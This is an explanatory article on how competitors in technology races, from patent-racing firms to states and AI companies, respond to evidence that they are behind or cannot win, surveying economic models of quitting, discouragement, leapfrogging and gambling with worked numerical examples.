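# How competitors respond to evidence that they cannot win a technology race

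## What does it mean to learn that a race cannot be won?

A technology race is a contest in which the first competitor to reach a technical goal gets much more than the others. Companies race for patents, states have raced to build weapons, and several AI companies are now racing to build the most capable systems. A losing competitor often realizes it will lose while it still has time to act. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what competitors do at that point, mostly with mathematical models of two firms pursuing one patent. Military strategists have asked how a strong state might persuade its rivals that competing is pointless.

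A contest is a race when there is a premium for coming first. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues note that a patent does not usually stop all imitation, but the payoff still jumps according to who makes the discovery first. The leader is the competitor closer to the goal, and a laggard is one further from it. Fudenberg and colleagues measure this distance by the expected time left until discovery if both firms spend the same, so a leader can still lose if the laggard gets lucky. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, use a coarser measure. Their research programme has two stages, and a firm is ahead when it has finished the first and its rival has not.

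The prize is the difference between what a competitor would have if it won and what it would have if a rival won, so two competitors in the same race can have different prizes. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, points out that the most a firm would bid for a patent is its profit with the new technology minus its profit without it. An established monopolist may have more at stake than a newcomer, since it keeps its monopoly if it wins and has to share the market if it loses. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied races in which the loser may also benefit, because it can license or copy the invention afterwards.

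Withdrawal means leaving a race already entered. Restraint means staying in the race but moving more slowly or taking more precautions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses "pacing" to mean that an AI company pauses or cuts the share of computing power that it gives to research. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that slows down stays in front as long as it moves at least as fast as its pursuer's own research, though the gap may shrink.

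Deterrence means persuading a rival not to start or continue an effort by changing what it expects to gain or lose. *Dissuasion Strategy* (Krepinevich, 2006), a study for the Pentagon, instead uses "deterrence" for stopping a rival from using a capability it has, and "dissuasion" for discouraging it from building one. The study quotes Stephen Cambone, a senior Pentagon official, who said in 2001 that rivals should understand before they start that some programmes "are not going to be winning efforts". Strategists use the term "deterrence by denial" for convincing a rival that its attempt would fail, rather than threatening to punish it.

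### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence that a race cannot be won usually shows that winning is unlikely, or that it would bring less than competitors had hoped. Few competitors learn that their chance of winning is exactly zero.

A competitor may be unable to win because a rival is too far ahead. Evidence of such a gap bears only on the trailing competitor's chances, since someone else will probably still reach the goal.

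A race may be unwinnable because nobody can reach the goal, or because the competitor's chosen method cannot reach it. The evidence is often a prolonged lack of success. In the model in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms do not know how hard the invention is. As time passes without success, they grow more pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race.

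Winning a race may not be worthwhile. A company can discover that the market is small, and a state can discover that the technology endangers whoever builds it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms developing a hazardous technology. In the model, firms stop advancing at an earlier point when the technology is more dangerous.

A race may be unwinnable because others can block a win or undo it. *Publish or Perish*, a law review article, describes firms that publish their findings when they are about to lose a patent race, so that the rival cannot win either. A state might likewise expect its competitors to match or destroy any advantage it gained from a new weapon.

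One technology can raise several of these doubts at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The paper argues that racing increases catastrophic risks even for the likely winner, and that the first to build it may not get the decisive advantage that made the race look worthwhile.

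### A rule for staying or quitting

Let p be a competitor's chance of winning if it stays, V the value of winning, L the value it gets if a rival wins, and c the cost it still has to pay. Suppose for now that somebody is bound to win. A competitor that quits then gets L. One that stays gets, on average, pV + (1 − p)L − c. Subtracting L from this shows that staying is better when

p(V − L) > c.

The prize is V − L, so the competitor should stay if its chance of winning times the prize exceeds the remaining cost. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, writes the payoff of a simple contest in nearly the same way, as the probability of winning times the value of the prize, minus effort.

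With V = 100, L = 0 and c = 10, the competitor needs a chance of winning above 10% to justify racing. If it regards a rival's victory as a disaster, so that L = −100, the prize (V − L) doubles to 200 and a chance above 5% is enough. In models of AI races, this dislike of a rival's success is called enmity. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the precipice* that greater enmity can make a race more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which officials tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system because they consider lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

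The rule also assumes that losing is worth the same whether or not the competitor stayed to the end, which is often false. A company that comes second may still have a product to sell, and Konrad remarks that a tennis player may prefer losing a final by three sets to two over losing it by three sets to none. If a competitor would receive 12 for staying and losing but nothing for quitting, and staying costs another 10, it is 2 better off staying even with no chance of winning, so learning that it cannot win gives it no reason to leave.

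Suppose a competitor has V = 100, L = 0 and c = 10, gets no consolation for losing, and has a 20% chance of winning. Its expected payoff from staying is 20 before costs, which exceeds c, so it stays. Each kind of evidence can change that decision by changing a different term.

| What the competitor learns | Term that changes | Example | Worth of staying, against a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is too far ahead | p falls | p drops from 20% to 5% | 5 |
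| Nobody can reach the goal | p falls to zero, for the rival as well | p drops from 20% to 0 | 0 |
| Winning is not worth having | V falls | V drops from 100 to 40 | 8 |
| Others would block or undo the win | p falls if they block it, V if they undo it | others block six wins in ten, so p drops to 8% | 8 |

In all four examples the competitor should quit, but the examples differ when L is low. A competitor that dreads its rival's victory has a strong reason to keep competing from behind. That reason disappears if the goal is impossible, because the rival cannot reach it either. If only the competitor's own method is hopeless, the rival may still win, so the reason remains. A similar distinction applies to wins that others would undo. If they would undo anybody's win, V and L move closer together and the prize shrinks for every competitor. If they would undo only one competitor's win, that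 competitor's V falls but its L does not change.

News that the technology is dangerous can have surprisingly little effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a state that races towards superintelligence a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose that this risk is the same whoever wins, and that a catastrophe leaves both competitors with −1,000. V falls from 100 to −65 and L from 0 to −150, so the prize shrinks only from 100 to 85, and the chance of winning needed to justify staying rises only from 10% to about 12%. Most of the danger cancels out because quitting does not remove it. The decision depends on the danger that the competitor's own participation adds. If staying raises the risk from 15% to 16%, the chance needed rises to about 24%. Even then the competitor has weighed only its own share of the added harm, which is why Gan expects AI companies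 that each follow their own interest to move faster than a common rule would allow.

The rule leaves out money already spent, because it is gone whether the competitor stays or quits. A firm that has spent 60, needs 10 more and has a 20% chance at a prize of 100 should carry on, although the project as a whole will lose money on average. If its chance falls to 5%, it should stop, despite the 60 already spent. Grossman and Shapiro likewise note that costs sunk at the start would not alter the analysis of their model as long as both firms chose to incur them. What the money bought does matter. In the simplest model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's chance of discovery at any moment depends on its accumulated experience, so past spending affects p.

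In the same model, early research loses money on average and pays off only because it builds experience. So c has to cover the rest of the race, not just the coming month, and a bad month does not prove that staying is a mistake. The rule also leaves out that competitors can decide again later. Grossman and Shapiro show that a firm may sensibly enter a race that it would leave as soon as it fell behind.

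### Responses other than quitting

A competitor that stays in the race may carry on as before. It may slow down, which saves money but lowers its chance of winning, or spend more to speed up and improve that chance. Gilbert describes models in which the firm behind spends more than the leader, because the leader can reduce its effort and rely on the knowledge it has built up. A competitor may also take a faster but riskier route. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

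A competitor may also change the goal. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) reports that firms that lose a patent race do less follow-on work and have to "invent around" the winner. A competitor may instead bargain. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, the leader can license its first-stage result to the laggard, which spares the laggard from repeating the work. But the two firms then compete at full intensity in the final stage, so a licence is worthwhile only when the saving outweighs the extra rivalry.

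The last option is to attack the rival. Publishing to spoil a rival's patent is a mild form of this. Leaders attack too, and Krepinevich counts Rome's destruction of Carthage in 146 BC as a preventive war against a possible challenger. Threats can make an attack by the weaker side more likely. In *Grand strategy*, an explainer on deterrence, McCallion (2025) stresses that a threat needs an implied assurance that the other side will not be harmed if it stops. In the terms of the rule, a state that expects ruin after giving up has a very low L, so even a slim chance of winning is enough to keep it fighting.

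### Beliefs, and what the rival will do

A competitor has to estimate its own p from what it sees, and the standard account of how it should do so is Bayesian updating. It starts with a probability that an idea is true, compares how likely the new evidence would be if the idea were true and if it were false, and adjusts the probability accordingly. Suppose a firm thinks its method has a 50% chance of being workable, and a workable method has a 40% chance of succeeding in any given year. A year without success would happen 60% of the time with a workable method and always with an unworkable one, so the firm's confidence should fall to 37.5%. After a second year without success, it should be about 26%. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) models firms that update this way as they watch a stream of signals, weighing the value of learning more against the cost of continuing.

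*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) considers a firm whose rival completes an intermediate step. The firm is now behind, but it has also learned that the project may be easier than it feared. If a firm is 37.5% confident that its method works, and would win half the time if it does, its chance of winning is about 19%. If the rival's success proves that the method works but cuts the firm's chance of winning a workable race from 50% to 25%, the firm's overall chance rises from about 19% to 25%.

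The value of staying also depends on what the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each competitor, in which none can do better by changing only its own. Suppose two firms compete for a market with room for only one. A firm that stays alone earns 40, two that stay lose 10 each, and a firm that quits earns nothing. It is an equilibrium for either firm to stay and the other to quit, even if the firm that stays is behind.

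Some equilibria depend on threats that a competitor would not carry out. The laggard might announce that it will continue whatever happens, and a leader that believed this would do best to quit. But if the leader kept going, the laggard would rather stop than face more losses. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it requires every strategy to be the best available from each point in the race onwards, including points that the competitors never expect to reach. Fudenberg and colleagues use this test to ask when a lead is enough to drive a rival out. In the extreme case, which they call ε-preemption, an arbitrarily small lead makes the laggard quit at once. If the laggard could bind itself to continue, its threat would be credible, and in their model it could then push out a leader with more experience.

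## When does a competitor that falls behind drop out?

In the earliest mathematical models of patent races, no firm could fall behind, so these models cannot be used to predict when a firm that does would drop out. Glenn Loury (1979), Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) and Jennifer Reinganum (1981, 1982) gave each firm a discovery rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that nobody has yet. A firm could raise this rate by doing more research, but its past research made no difference. With a discovery rate of 0.2 a year, a firm can expect to wait five years for success, and after ten years without success it can still expect to wait another five.

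In the patent race models of Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum, a firm that learned its rival had a ten-year head start would have no reason to change its plans. The firms respond instead to how many rivals they have. In Loury's model, they pay for all their research at the start, and each does less when there are more rivals. In Lee and Wilde's model, they pay as they go, and each works faster when there are more rivals. Reinganum's model lets firms adjust their research to one another's accumulated knowledge, but in equilibrium they ignore it. Vickers (1985), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure*, remarks that these are not properly models of races, since past effort matters in a race.

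### How a tiny lead can end a race

In the models of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's position in the race matters because experience raises its discovery rate. In the simplest one, a firm either spends a fixed amount per year on research or does none, and its experience is how long it has been doing research. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if two firms both continued until one made the discovery, each would expect a loss. One firm starts slightly earlier, and the other can never catch up in experience, though it may still make the discovery first by luck.

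As a simplified example, suppose a firm has no chance of success in its first ten years of research and a discovery rate of 0.2 a year after that. Research costs 5 a year, the prize is 100, and interest is ignored. A lone firm spends 50 over the first ten years and another 25, on average, before the discovery, so it expects a profit of 25. If two firms start together and never quit, each wins half the time, and the first discovery comes on average two and a half years after the tenth year. Each firm therefore expects to win 50 and spend 62.5, a loss of 12.5.

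Now let firm A start one month before firm B. The way to solve the race is to work backwards:

- After about 2.4 years, A has so little left to pay that it would break even against a rival that never quit. From then on it has no reason to leave.
- B has a month less experience at that moment. It would expect to lose about 1.7 by staying, so it quits.
- A can foresee this and is willing to hold on until then. Nobody can make the discovery in those years, so B's presence costs A nothing.
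- B can foresee that A will hold on, so anything B spends in the meantime is wasted. It does best to quit at once.

A firm that falls slightly behind can drop out even if it would have won 49% of the time had both firms stayed to the end. A lead of one day has the same effect as a lead of one month. This is called ε-preemption. Fudenberg and colleagues prove it for discovery rates that rise smoothly with experience, assuming that a firm that stops research cannot come back. Earlier models produced the same outcome by leaving out luck. In this model, the follower has a good chance of getting lucky, but it quits because it has no chance of becoming the favourite.

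### How a laggard can stay in

The argument fails if B can leapfrog A, meaning that B's expected time to the goal becomes shorter than A's. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this can happen when research has separate stages. A firm with less experience may, by luck, finish the first stage before its rival and take the lead.

Consider a race with two stages and a discovery rate of 0.2 a year in each, whatever a firm's experience. The prize is 100 and the interest rate is 5% a year. Research costs 8 a year in the first stage and 5 a year in the second. The value of any position is the net amount a firm expects to gain per year, divided by the interest rate plus the rates of all the events that would end that position. Working backwards from the finish:

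- A firm alone in the second stage expects (0.2 × 100 − 5) / (0.05 + 0.2) = 60.
- If both firms are in the second stage, each expects (0.2 × 100 − 5) / (0.05 + 0.4) = 33.3.
- If one firm has passed the first stage and the other has not, the laggard expects (0.2 × 33.3 − 8) / (0.05 + 0.4) = −3.0 from staying, so it quits.
- Before either has passed the first stage, each expects (0.2 × 60 − 8) / (0.05 + 0.4) = 8.9, so both enter.

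The laggard quits even though it would win a quarter of the time if it stayed. It has an even chance of finishing the first stage before its rival finishes the second, and then an even chance of winning. The race is big enough for two firms, since each would expect a profit of about 2 at the outset even if both had to stay to the end. But a firm that has fallen behind can no longer make the profit it might have made from the lead, and what it can still expect to win does not cover the cost of catching up.

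If first-stage research costs 5 a year instead of 8, the laggard expects a net gain of 3.7 and stays in the race, even though its chance of winning is still 25%. The break-even cost is about 6.7 a year, so a modest change in the cost of catching up can change a laggard's decision. When the laggard stays, the value of the leader's position falls from 60 to about 48.

When experience does raise the discovery rate in the first stage, the follower may stay in the race for a limited time. Early on, it could finish the stage first and drive the leader out. But the longer the leader has worked, the closer it probably is to finishing the stage too, and after a certain date it would continue even if the follower overtook it. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the follower may quit at the start, quit at that date, or stay in, depending on the costs and the prize.

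Leapfrogging can also happen because firms see each other's progress late. In another of their models, the goal is a known number of steps away. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost of one, and it learns its rival's choice only afterwards. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, however large the prize. A firm that is one step behind might catch up before the leader can react.

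Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 8 and two cost 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower two, and a coin toss settles a tie. If the leader were sure that the follower would quit, it would take one step, and the follower could then tie by sprinting, which means taking two steps at once. If the leader were sure that the follower would sprint, it would take two steps, and the follower would lose 20. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. The leader takes one step 40% of the time and two steps otherwise, while the follower quits 76% of the time and sprints otherwise. The follower wins about one race in twenty and, on average, breaks even on its sprints. As the delay in observation shrinks, the gap that a follower can hope to close shrinks too, until ε-preemption returns.

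### Who counts as being behind?

A competitor can be further from the goal than its rival and still have the advantage. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies two players who take turns buying progress towards a finishing line. The players can differ in how much they value the prize, how heavily they discount the future and how efficiently they turn money into progress. From many positions, one player is safe because it would outdo any effort its rival could afford. The rival then spends nothing, and the safe player proceeds as if it were alone.

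In the remaining positions, which Vickers calls trigger zones, whoever moves first reaches a safe position and the other gives up. These zones disappear as the time between turns shrinks, at least under conditions that Vickers considers plausible, so the starting position almost always determines the winner. In an example from the thesis, progress grows with the square root of spending and both players discount the future equally. A player that values the prize four times as highly will then win from almost twice as far away. A competitor therefore needs to know how much its rival values the prize, as well as how far ahead the rival is.

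### Slowing down without leaving

When competitors can vary their effort, the one behind may ease off instead of quitting. Vickers analysed a tug-of-war, in which the prize goes to the first player to get a set number of stages ahead. In the model, doubling the speed of research quadruples its cost per unit of time. The table shows each player's effort, where 100 is their effort when they are level.

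| Lead | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's chance of winning the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| One stage | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Two stages | 50 | 12.5 | 80% |
| Three stages | 12.5 | 1.6 | 89% |

In models where very slow research costs almost nothing, a laggard never stops completely. In the models of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm has to pay a minimum amount to stay in the race, so a discouraged laggard drops out. In practice, whether a laggard drops out depends partly on whether its project can continue slowly at little cost.

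Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. The result also holds, under certain conditions, for races to a fixed finish line. Grossman and Shapiro found the same pattern in their two-stage race. In Vickers's numerical solution of a three-stage race, a competitor with one stage left works 43% less hard when its rival is one stage behind than when they are level, and 75% less hard when its rival is two stages behind. It wins about 80% of the time when its rival is one stage behind.

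Konrad calls this fall in effort the discouragement effect, and explains it by what each side gains from winning the next battle. Suppose two players fight a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, and each player's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the total effort. If each wins one of the first two battles, each spends 25 on the last one and expects a net gain of 25. In the second battle, the leader therefore has 75 at stake, because it gets 100 if it wins and a tie worth 25 if it loses. The laggard has only 25 at stake, because it gets a tie worth 25 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

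In equilibrium the leader spends about 14 on this second battle and the laggard about 5. The leader can lose this battle and still win the contest, and that alone would cut its spending from 25 to about 18 if the laggard still spent 25. Because the laggard spends less than that, the leader cuts its spending further, to about 14. The leader wins the contest seven times out of eight.

The effect is stronger when the bigger spender always wins the battle. Two players then compete so hard while they are level that neither expects to profit. A player that falls behind has nothing to gain from catching up, so it gives up after its first defeat. The first battle therefore in effect decides the contest, and the players fight it as if it were the last. Konrad reports the same result for tugs-of-war, where the players fight hard only while they are level.

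In elimination contests, discouragement sets in before anyone has fallen behind, because the winner of one round has to spend more effort in the next. Suppose four contestants play two semi-finals and a final, and only the champion receives a prize, worth 100. Each contestant's chance of winning a match equals their share of the total effort spent on it. Each finalist spends 25 for an even chance at the prize, so a place in the final is worth only 25 (expected winnings of 50 minus the 25 spent). Each semi-finalist therefore spends just 6.25.

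The effect is stronger when a lead is more secure. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that in a long tug-of-war, a player with a large enough lead is almost certain to win, even when the finish is still far away. They attribute this to the lasting value of early victories. In a contest that requires a certain number of wins in a row, by contrast, a single defeat wipes out the lead. If the required run is long, a player a few battles behind still has almost an even chance of winning, and the two sides together spend nearly the whole value of the prize. The same happens in a tug-of-war that sometimes randomly resets to its starting point. By this reasoning, a laggard has more reason to persist in a field where new methods often make old advantages worthless.

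Laboratory evidence is mixed. *Racing with uncertainty*, a patent-race experiment, found only limited support for the theory, while Kassab and Xie (2025) found that effort was highest among tied players and lowest among followers. Not all theorists expect laggards to ease off. In a model by Ulrich Doraszelski, the firm that is behind can work harder than the leader.

### What would keep the laggard in the race?

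The prediction that a laggard will quit relies on strong assumptions, and the two-stage example shows how easily they can fail. In the version with a first-stage cost of 8, the laggard expects to lose 3 by staying.

The firm that falls behind quits because it knows its rival has passed the first stage. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that this news becomes public immediately. If it stayed secret, the firm would have to guess whether it was behind. After five years in the first stage, if its rival is still at work and no one has a patent, it should estimate a 50% chance that the rival has moved on. It might then continue when it is behind or quit when it is level.

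The example also gives the loser nothing. If a firm still in the race when its rival won received a consolation prize of 5, one-twentieth of the main prize, staying would be worthwhile. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that prizes for winning individual battles can also sustain effort.

Finally, the laggard in the example feels no enmity toward its rival. If it counted the rival's victory as a loss of 20, a fifth of the main prize, staying in the race would be slightly better than quitting, though it would still expect to be worse off than if the race had never begun.

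Stronger hostility can also stop a race. Vickers considered a race in which one player, such as an established monopolist, wants only to prevent the other from winning. The challenger has to pay to get all the way to the finish, while the blocker needs only to reach a position from which it could beat the challenger if it had to. In this model, which ignores discounting, the challenger may give up even if it is closer to the goal, more efficient and more strongly motivated, and then neither side does any research.

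Konrad describes a similar stalemate in a tug-of-war where the loss from defeat exceeds the gain from victory. A player close to defeat fights so hard that its opponent gains nothing by pushing it there. Both may then stay near the middle indefinitely and make no effort.

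## When does a competitor that falls behind try harder or gamble?

If a leader can rely on its past research, it may ease off, and the laggard may then work harder than the leader does. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, developed a model of such a race, partly to explain cases like the Human Genome Project, which sped up after the company Celera challenged it. In the model, each of two firms has a stock of knowledge, z, and chooses its current research effort, u. Its discovery rate is

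h = λu + γz^ψ.

A competitor's chance of an immediate discovery depends on its current effort, weighted by λ, and on the knowledge it has built up through past effort, weighted by γ. This knowledge shrinks over time as staff leave and skills fade. Each unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the chance of discovery when ψ is 1, and more than the unit before it when ψ is above 1. If γ is zero, past work makes no difference, as in Reinganum's model.

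### Why the leader eases off

Let V be the value of winning, S the value of a firm's current position in the race, and K the amount by which one more unit of knowledge would raise S. If effort costs u^η/η a year, where η is above 1, a firm's best level of effort is

u = (λ(V − S) + K)^(1/(η − 1)).

Effort may produce the discovery at once, which would lift the firm from S to V, and it adds knowledge that may help later. Both benefits shrink once a firm knows a lot, because it will probably win anyway and S is already close to V. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect, and it would apply even to a firm with no rivals.

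As a simplified example, suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, the interest rate is 5%, λ is 0.05 and η is 2. Neither firm learns anything new during the race, so K is zero. The leader's existing knowledge gives it a discovery rate of 0.2 a year before it does any more work, and the laggard has no such knowledge. In equilibrium:

- The leader's position is worth 51, so a discovery would gain it 49. It spends 3.0 a year, which raises its discovery rate to 0.32.
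- The laggard's position is worth 21, so a discovery would gain it 79. It spends 7.8 a year, which gives it a discovery rate of 0.20.

The laggard spends more than twice as much as the leader and wins 38% of the time. If it only matched the leader's spending, it would win 27% of the time.

Doraszelski solved the full model numerically for 1,458 combinations of parameters and discarded a few per cent because of numerical problems. When ψ was 1, the laggard always outspent the leader and the gap in knowledge narrowed, but the laggard usually remained the underdog. In one case, the leader started with 1.5 times its long-run level of knowledge and the laggard started with none. The laggard won 14% of the races that ended almost immediately, and 28% once longer races were included. The leader could ease off without losing much of its advantage.

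When ψ was 2, the laggard outspent the leader from every position in only 13% of cases. More often, it had to build up a fair amount of knowledge before it worked harder than the leader.

These results also depend on knowledge being useful without further effort. Doraszelski describes, for instance, a laboratory that has already started growing cultures of bacteria, which may produce a discovery even if the laboratory starts no more. In other projects, knowledge helps only those who keep working. Suppose the leader's knowledge in the example doubled the effect of its current effort, but gave it no chance of a discovery if it stopped. The leader would then work about 20% harder than the laggard, and the laggard would win only 29% of the time. Doraszelski acknowledges that multiplying knowledge by effort, instead of adding them, would tend to favour the leader.

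### How a firm answers its rival's progress

A laggard that works harder than the leader may still reduce its effort as the leader pulls further ahead. A rival's progress makes an immediate discovery more attractive, but it also means the race will probably end sooner, which leaves less time for new knowledge to pay off.

In Doraszelski's solutions, when a rival's knowledge grows, a firm with a large stock of knowledge raises its effort and a firm with a small stock cuts its effort. Doraszelski's explanation is that when the race is likely to end soon, a firm can spend heavily without having to keep it up for long. In one set of solutions with ψ equal to 1, the response also depended on the value of the patent. Firms responded to a rival's gains by cutting their effort when the patent was worth little, and by raising it when the patent was worth a hundred times more.

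Competition is not always fiercest when the firms are level, although it is in many of the models with separate stages. In the simplified example, the two firms together spend 10.8 a year. If the same total knowledge were divided equally between them, they would spend 10.0, or 5.0 each. Doraszelski found the same pattern whenever ψ was 1. When ψ was 2, competition was fiercest between equals in 74% of cases.

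A laggard can also outwork its rival in a series of separate contests where winning one gives a player an advantage later. Clark, Nilssen and Sand (2014), in *Keep On Fighting*, found that the laggard's expected effort exceeds its rival's at some stage of such a series.

### Why a bad bet can be the best choice

A laggard may gamble when ordinary work can't close the gap. Suppose it is three steps behind and has one move left, while the leader has none. It can advance two steps for certain, or try a method that has a 30% chance of advancing it four steps and otherwise gains nothing. The gamble advances it only 1.2 steps on average, but gives it a 30% chance of winning, whereas the safe move would still leave it behind. If the prize is worth 100, the gamble is worth taking at any cost below 30.

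The same gamble would be a mistake for a competitor one step behind, because the safe move would certainly win. A competitor five steps behind cannot win with either move and should save its money. If the leader also had a move left, it could take the two safe steps and get too far ahead to be caught, so it would have no reason to gamble.

Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied an ongoing contest in which players can make their progress more or less variable but cannot change its average. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Under one further condition, both take risks while neither has a large lead, so one of them soon becomes dominant. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, likewise gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard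 chooses a risky one.

A laggard can also gamble by doing something different from the leader, even if its method is no riskier in itself. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, gives the example of two laboratories looking for better superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Both laboratories would get the same result from testing the same material. Suppose one material has a 50% chance of working and another has a 45% chance. If both test the first, they succeed or fail together and the gap cannot change. If the laggard tests the second while the leader tests the first, the gap narrows with probability 22.5% and widens with probability 27.5%. The laggard may accept these odds because it has more to gain from catching up than to lose from falling further behind.

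The leader would rather test the same material as the laggard, so each tries to be unpredictable. Cabral shows that when one material is only slightly more promising and the lead is large, the leader tests that material more often than the laggard does, so the gap grows on average. If one material is much more promising, both laboratories test it. Cabral compares the leader to the leading boat in a two-boat sailing race, which copies its rival's moves to protect its lead. With three or more competitors, the leader cannot simply copy one rival, and Cabral suspects that the best strategy is more complicated.

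### Gambling first and quitting later

In Cabral's model of the two laboratories, the laggard has a fixed budget and cannot quit. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a race in which competitors can either gamble or quit. Both pay a running cost, and only the leader can make the discovery. Each can make steady progress or use a risky method.

A laggard that stays in this race always gambles. If it chose steady progress, the leader could do the same, and the gap would never change. The laggard would be paying to stay in a race it was bound to lose. It therefore prefers a risky method, even one that makes less progress on average, as long as the gap is small enough. Once the gap reaches a certain size, the laggard quits.

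Suppose the prize is 100, the leader's discovery rate is 0.2 a year, the interest rate is 5% and staying in the race costs 5 a year. The risky method makes as much progress on average as the steady one, but over a year it typically moves the gap up or down by about one year's worth of steady progress. Solving the model for these numbers gives the following limits:

- The laggard gambles until it is about 2.0 years behind, and then quits.
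- If staying costs 10 a year, it quits when it is about 1.2 years behind.
- If staying costs 5 but the risky method is only half as variable, it quits when it is about 1.0 year behind.

As the variability falls towards zero, so does the largest gap that the laggard will tolerate, and the result becomes ε-preemption. As the discovery rate increases, the largest tolerable gap rises at first and then falls, because a higher rate makes the lead more valuable but also gives the laggard less time to catch up.

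The leader may gamble too. If the risky method is slightly better on average than the steady one, the leader uses it when the laggard is close to quitting, hoping to drive the laggard out. At that point the leader is far enough ahead to withstand a setback. If the risky method is much better, both use it all the time.

### Switching to an unconventional method

A laggard may also choose a method with a lower chance of success because the usual method has become too expensive. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews (2016) studied firms competing to make successive improvements to a product. A laggard can overtake the leader with one success. The usual method costs more the further behind the laggard is, because it has more knowledge and skills to acquire. An unconventional method is less likely to work, but its cost does not depend on the size of the gap.

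Suppose a firm would gain 100 by overtaking the leader. A year's attempt with the standard method has a 30% chance of success and costs 10, 13, 18 or 26, depending on whether the firm is one, two, three or four steps behind. An unconventional attempt has a 20% chance and always costs 10. The standard attempt is worth an average of 20, 17, 12 or 4 after costs, and the unconventional one is always worth an average of 10, so the firm should switch only when it is four steps behind.

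Andrews illustrates the idea with two physicists at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller. In the 1980s, most researchers expected the next advance in superconductivity to come from organic compounds. Neither man was an expert on them, and learning the field would have taken a long time. They tried a different family of materials, the perovskites, and found a superconductor that worked at a far higher temperature than any known before.

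In the model, a laggard that has switched keeps to the unconventional method until it succeeds. Its effort no longer depends on the gap, so the leader cannot discourage it by moving further ahead. The option to switch also affects firms that are nearly level, because it makes falling far behind less harmful. In Andrews's simulations, making the unconventional method slightly cheaper leads both firms to work less hard when the gap is small. The laggard works harder after switching, so it spends less time far behind.

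### How to tell these responses apart

In these models, the laggard has different options than in those that predict quitting or discouragement, and the leader's advantage works differently. In Doraszelski's model, the laggard can cut its effort and costs to zero without leaving the race, so it never has a reason to quit. In the section's other models, the laggard can use a method that might close a gap too wide for ordinary research. The table shows what an observer would expect to see in each case.

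| Why the laggard acts as it does | Its spending | Its methods | What happens as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot recover the cost of staying (ε-preemption) | Stops | None | It has already left |
| It has less to gain from the next success than the leader has | Below the leader's | Like the leader's | It spends still less |
| The leader's past knowledge replaces current effort | Above the leader's | Like the leader's | It may spend more or less |
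| Only an unlikely success would let it catch up | Continues | Riskier than the leader's, or different | It keeps gambling, then quits |
| The usual method has become too expensive | Falls, then levels off | Switches to an unconventional one | It keeps going at the same pace |

An observer who looks only at a laggard's spending could therefore wrongly conclude that it is giving up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, which models a two-stage race, the laggard invests less than the leader but is more likely to choose a riskier path.

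A deadline does not always lead to a gamble either. *To Fight or to Give Up?* models a contest in which the player in front at a fixed deadline wins, and luck affects performance. Effort is high while the players are level and falls sharply once one takes the lead. The laggard in the example of the last move gambles instead because it can choose a method with more variable results.

An observer would need to know which methods each competitor chose, and how likely they seemed to succeed at the time, to identify a gamble. The outcome is a poor guide, since a sensible long shot usually fails. A competitor may also take a risk for reasons that have little to do with how far behind it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants were more likely to choose the faster, unsafe option after their opponent had just done so.

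An observer could test Doraszelski's explanation by watching what happens when a leader pauses its research. If the leader still makes discoveries at nearly the same rate, its past work is replacing current effort, and its rivals have a reason to work harder. If its discoveries stop, its knowledge was useful only in combination with new work.

Any comparison of how hard competitors try after falling behind should include every competitor that was in the race before the gap opened. If it leaves out those that quit, falling behind may appear to make competitors work harder, even if most of those that fell behind gave up.

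## What happens when the goal may be out of reach for everyone?

In most of the models so far, competitors know that the goal can be reached, so a rival's progress affects only their chance of getting there first. If they are unsure, a rival's results are also evidence about whether the goal can be reached. A rival's failure, for example, may mean that no one can reach it.

### How failure lowers confidence

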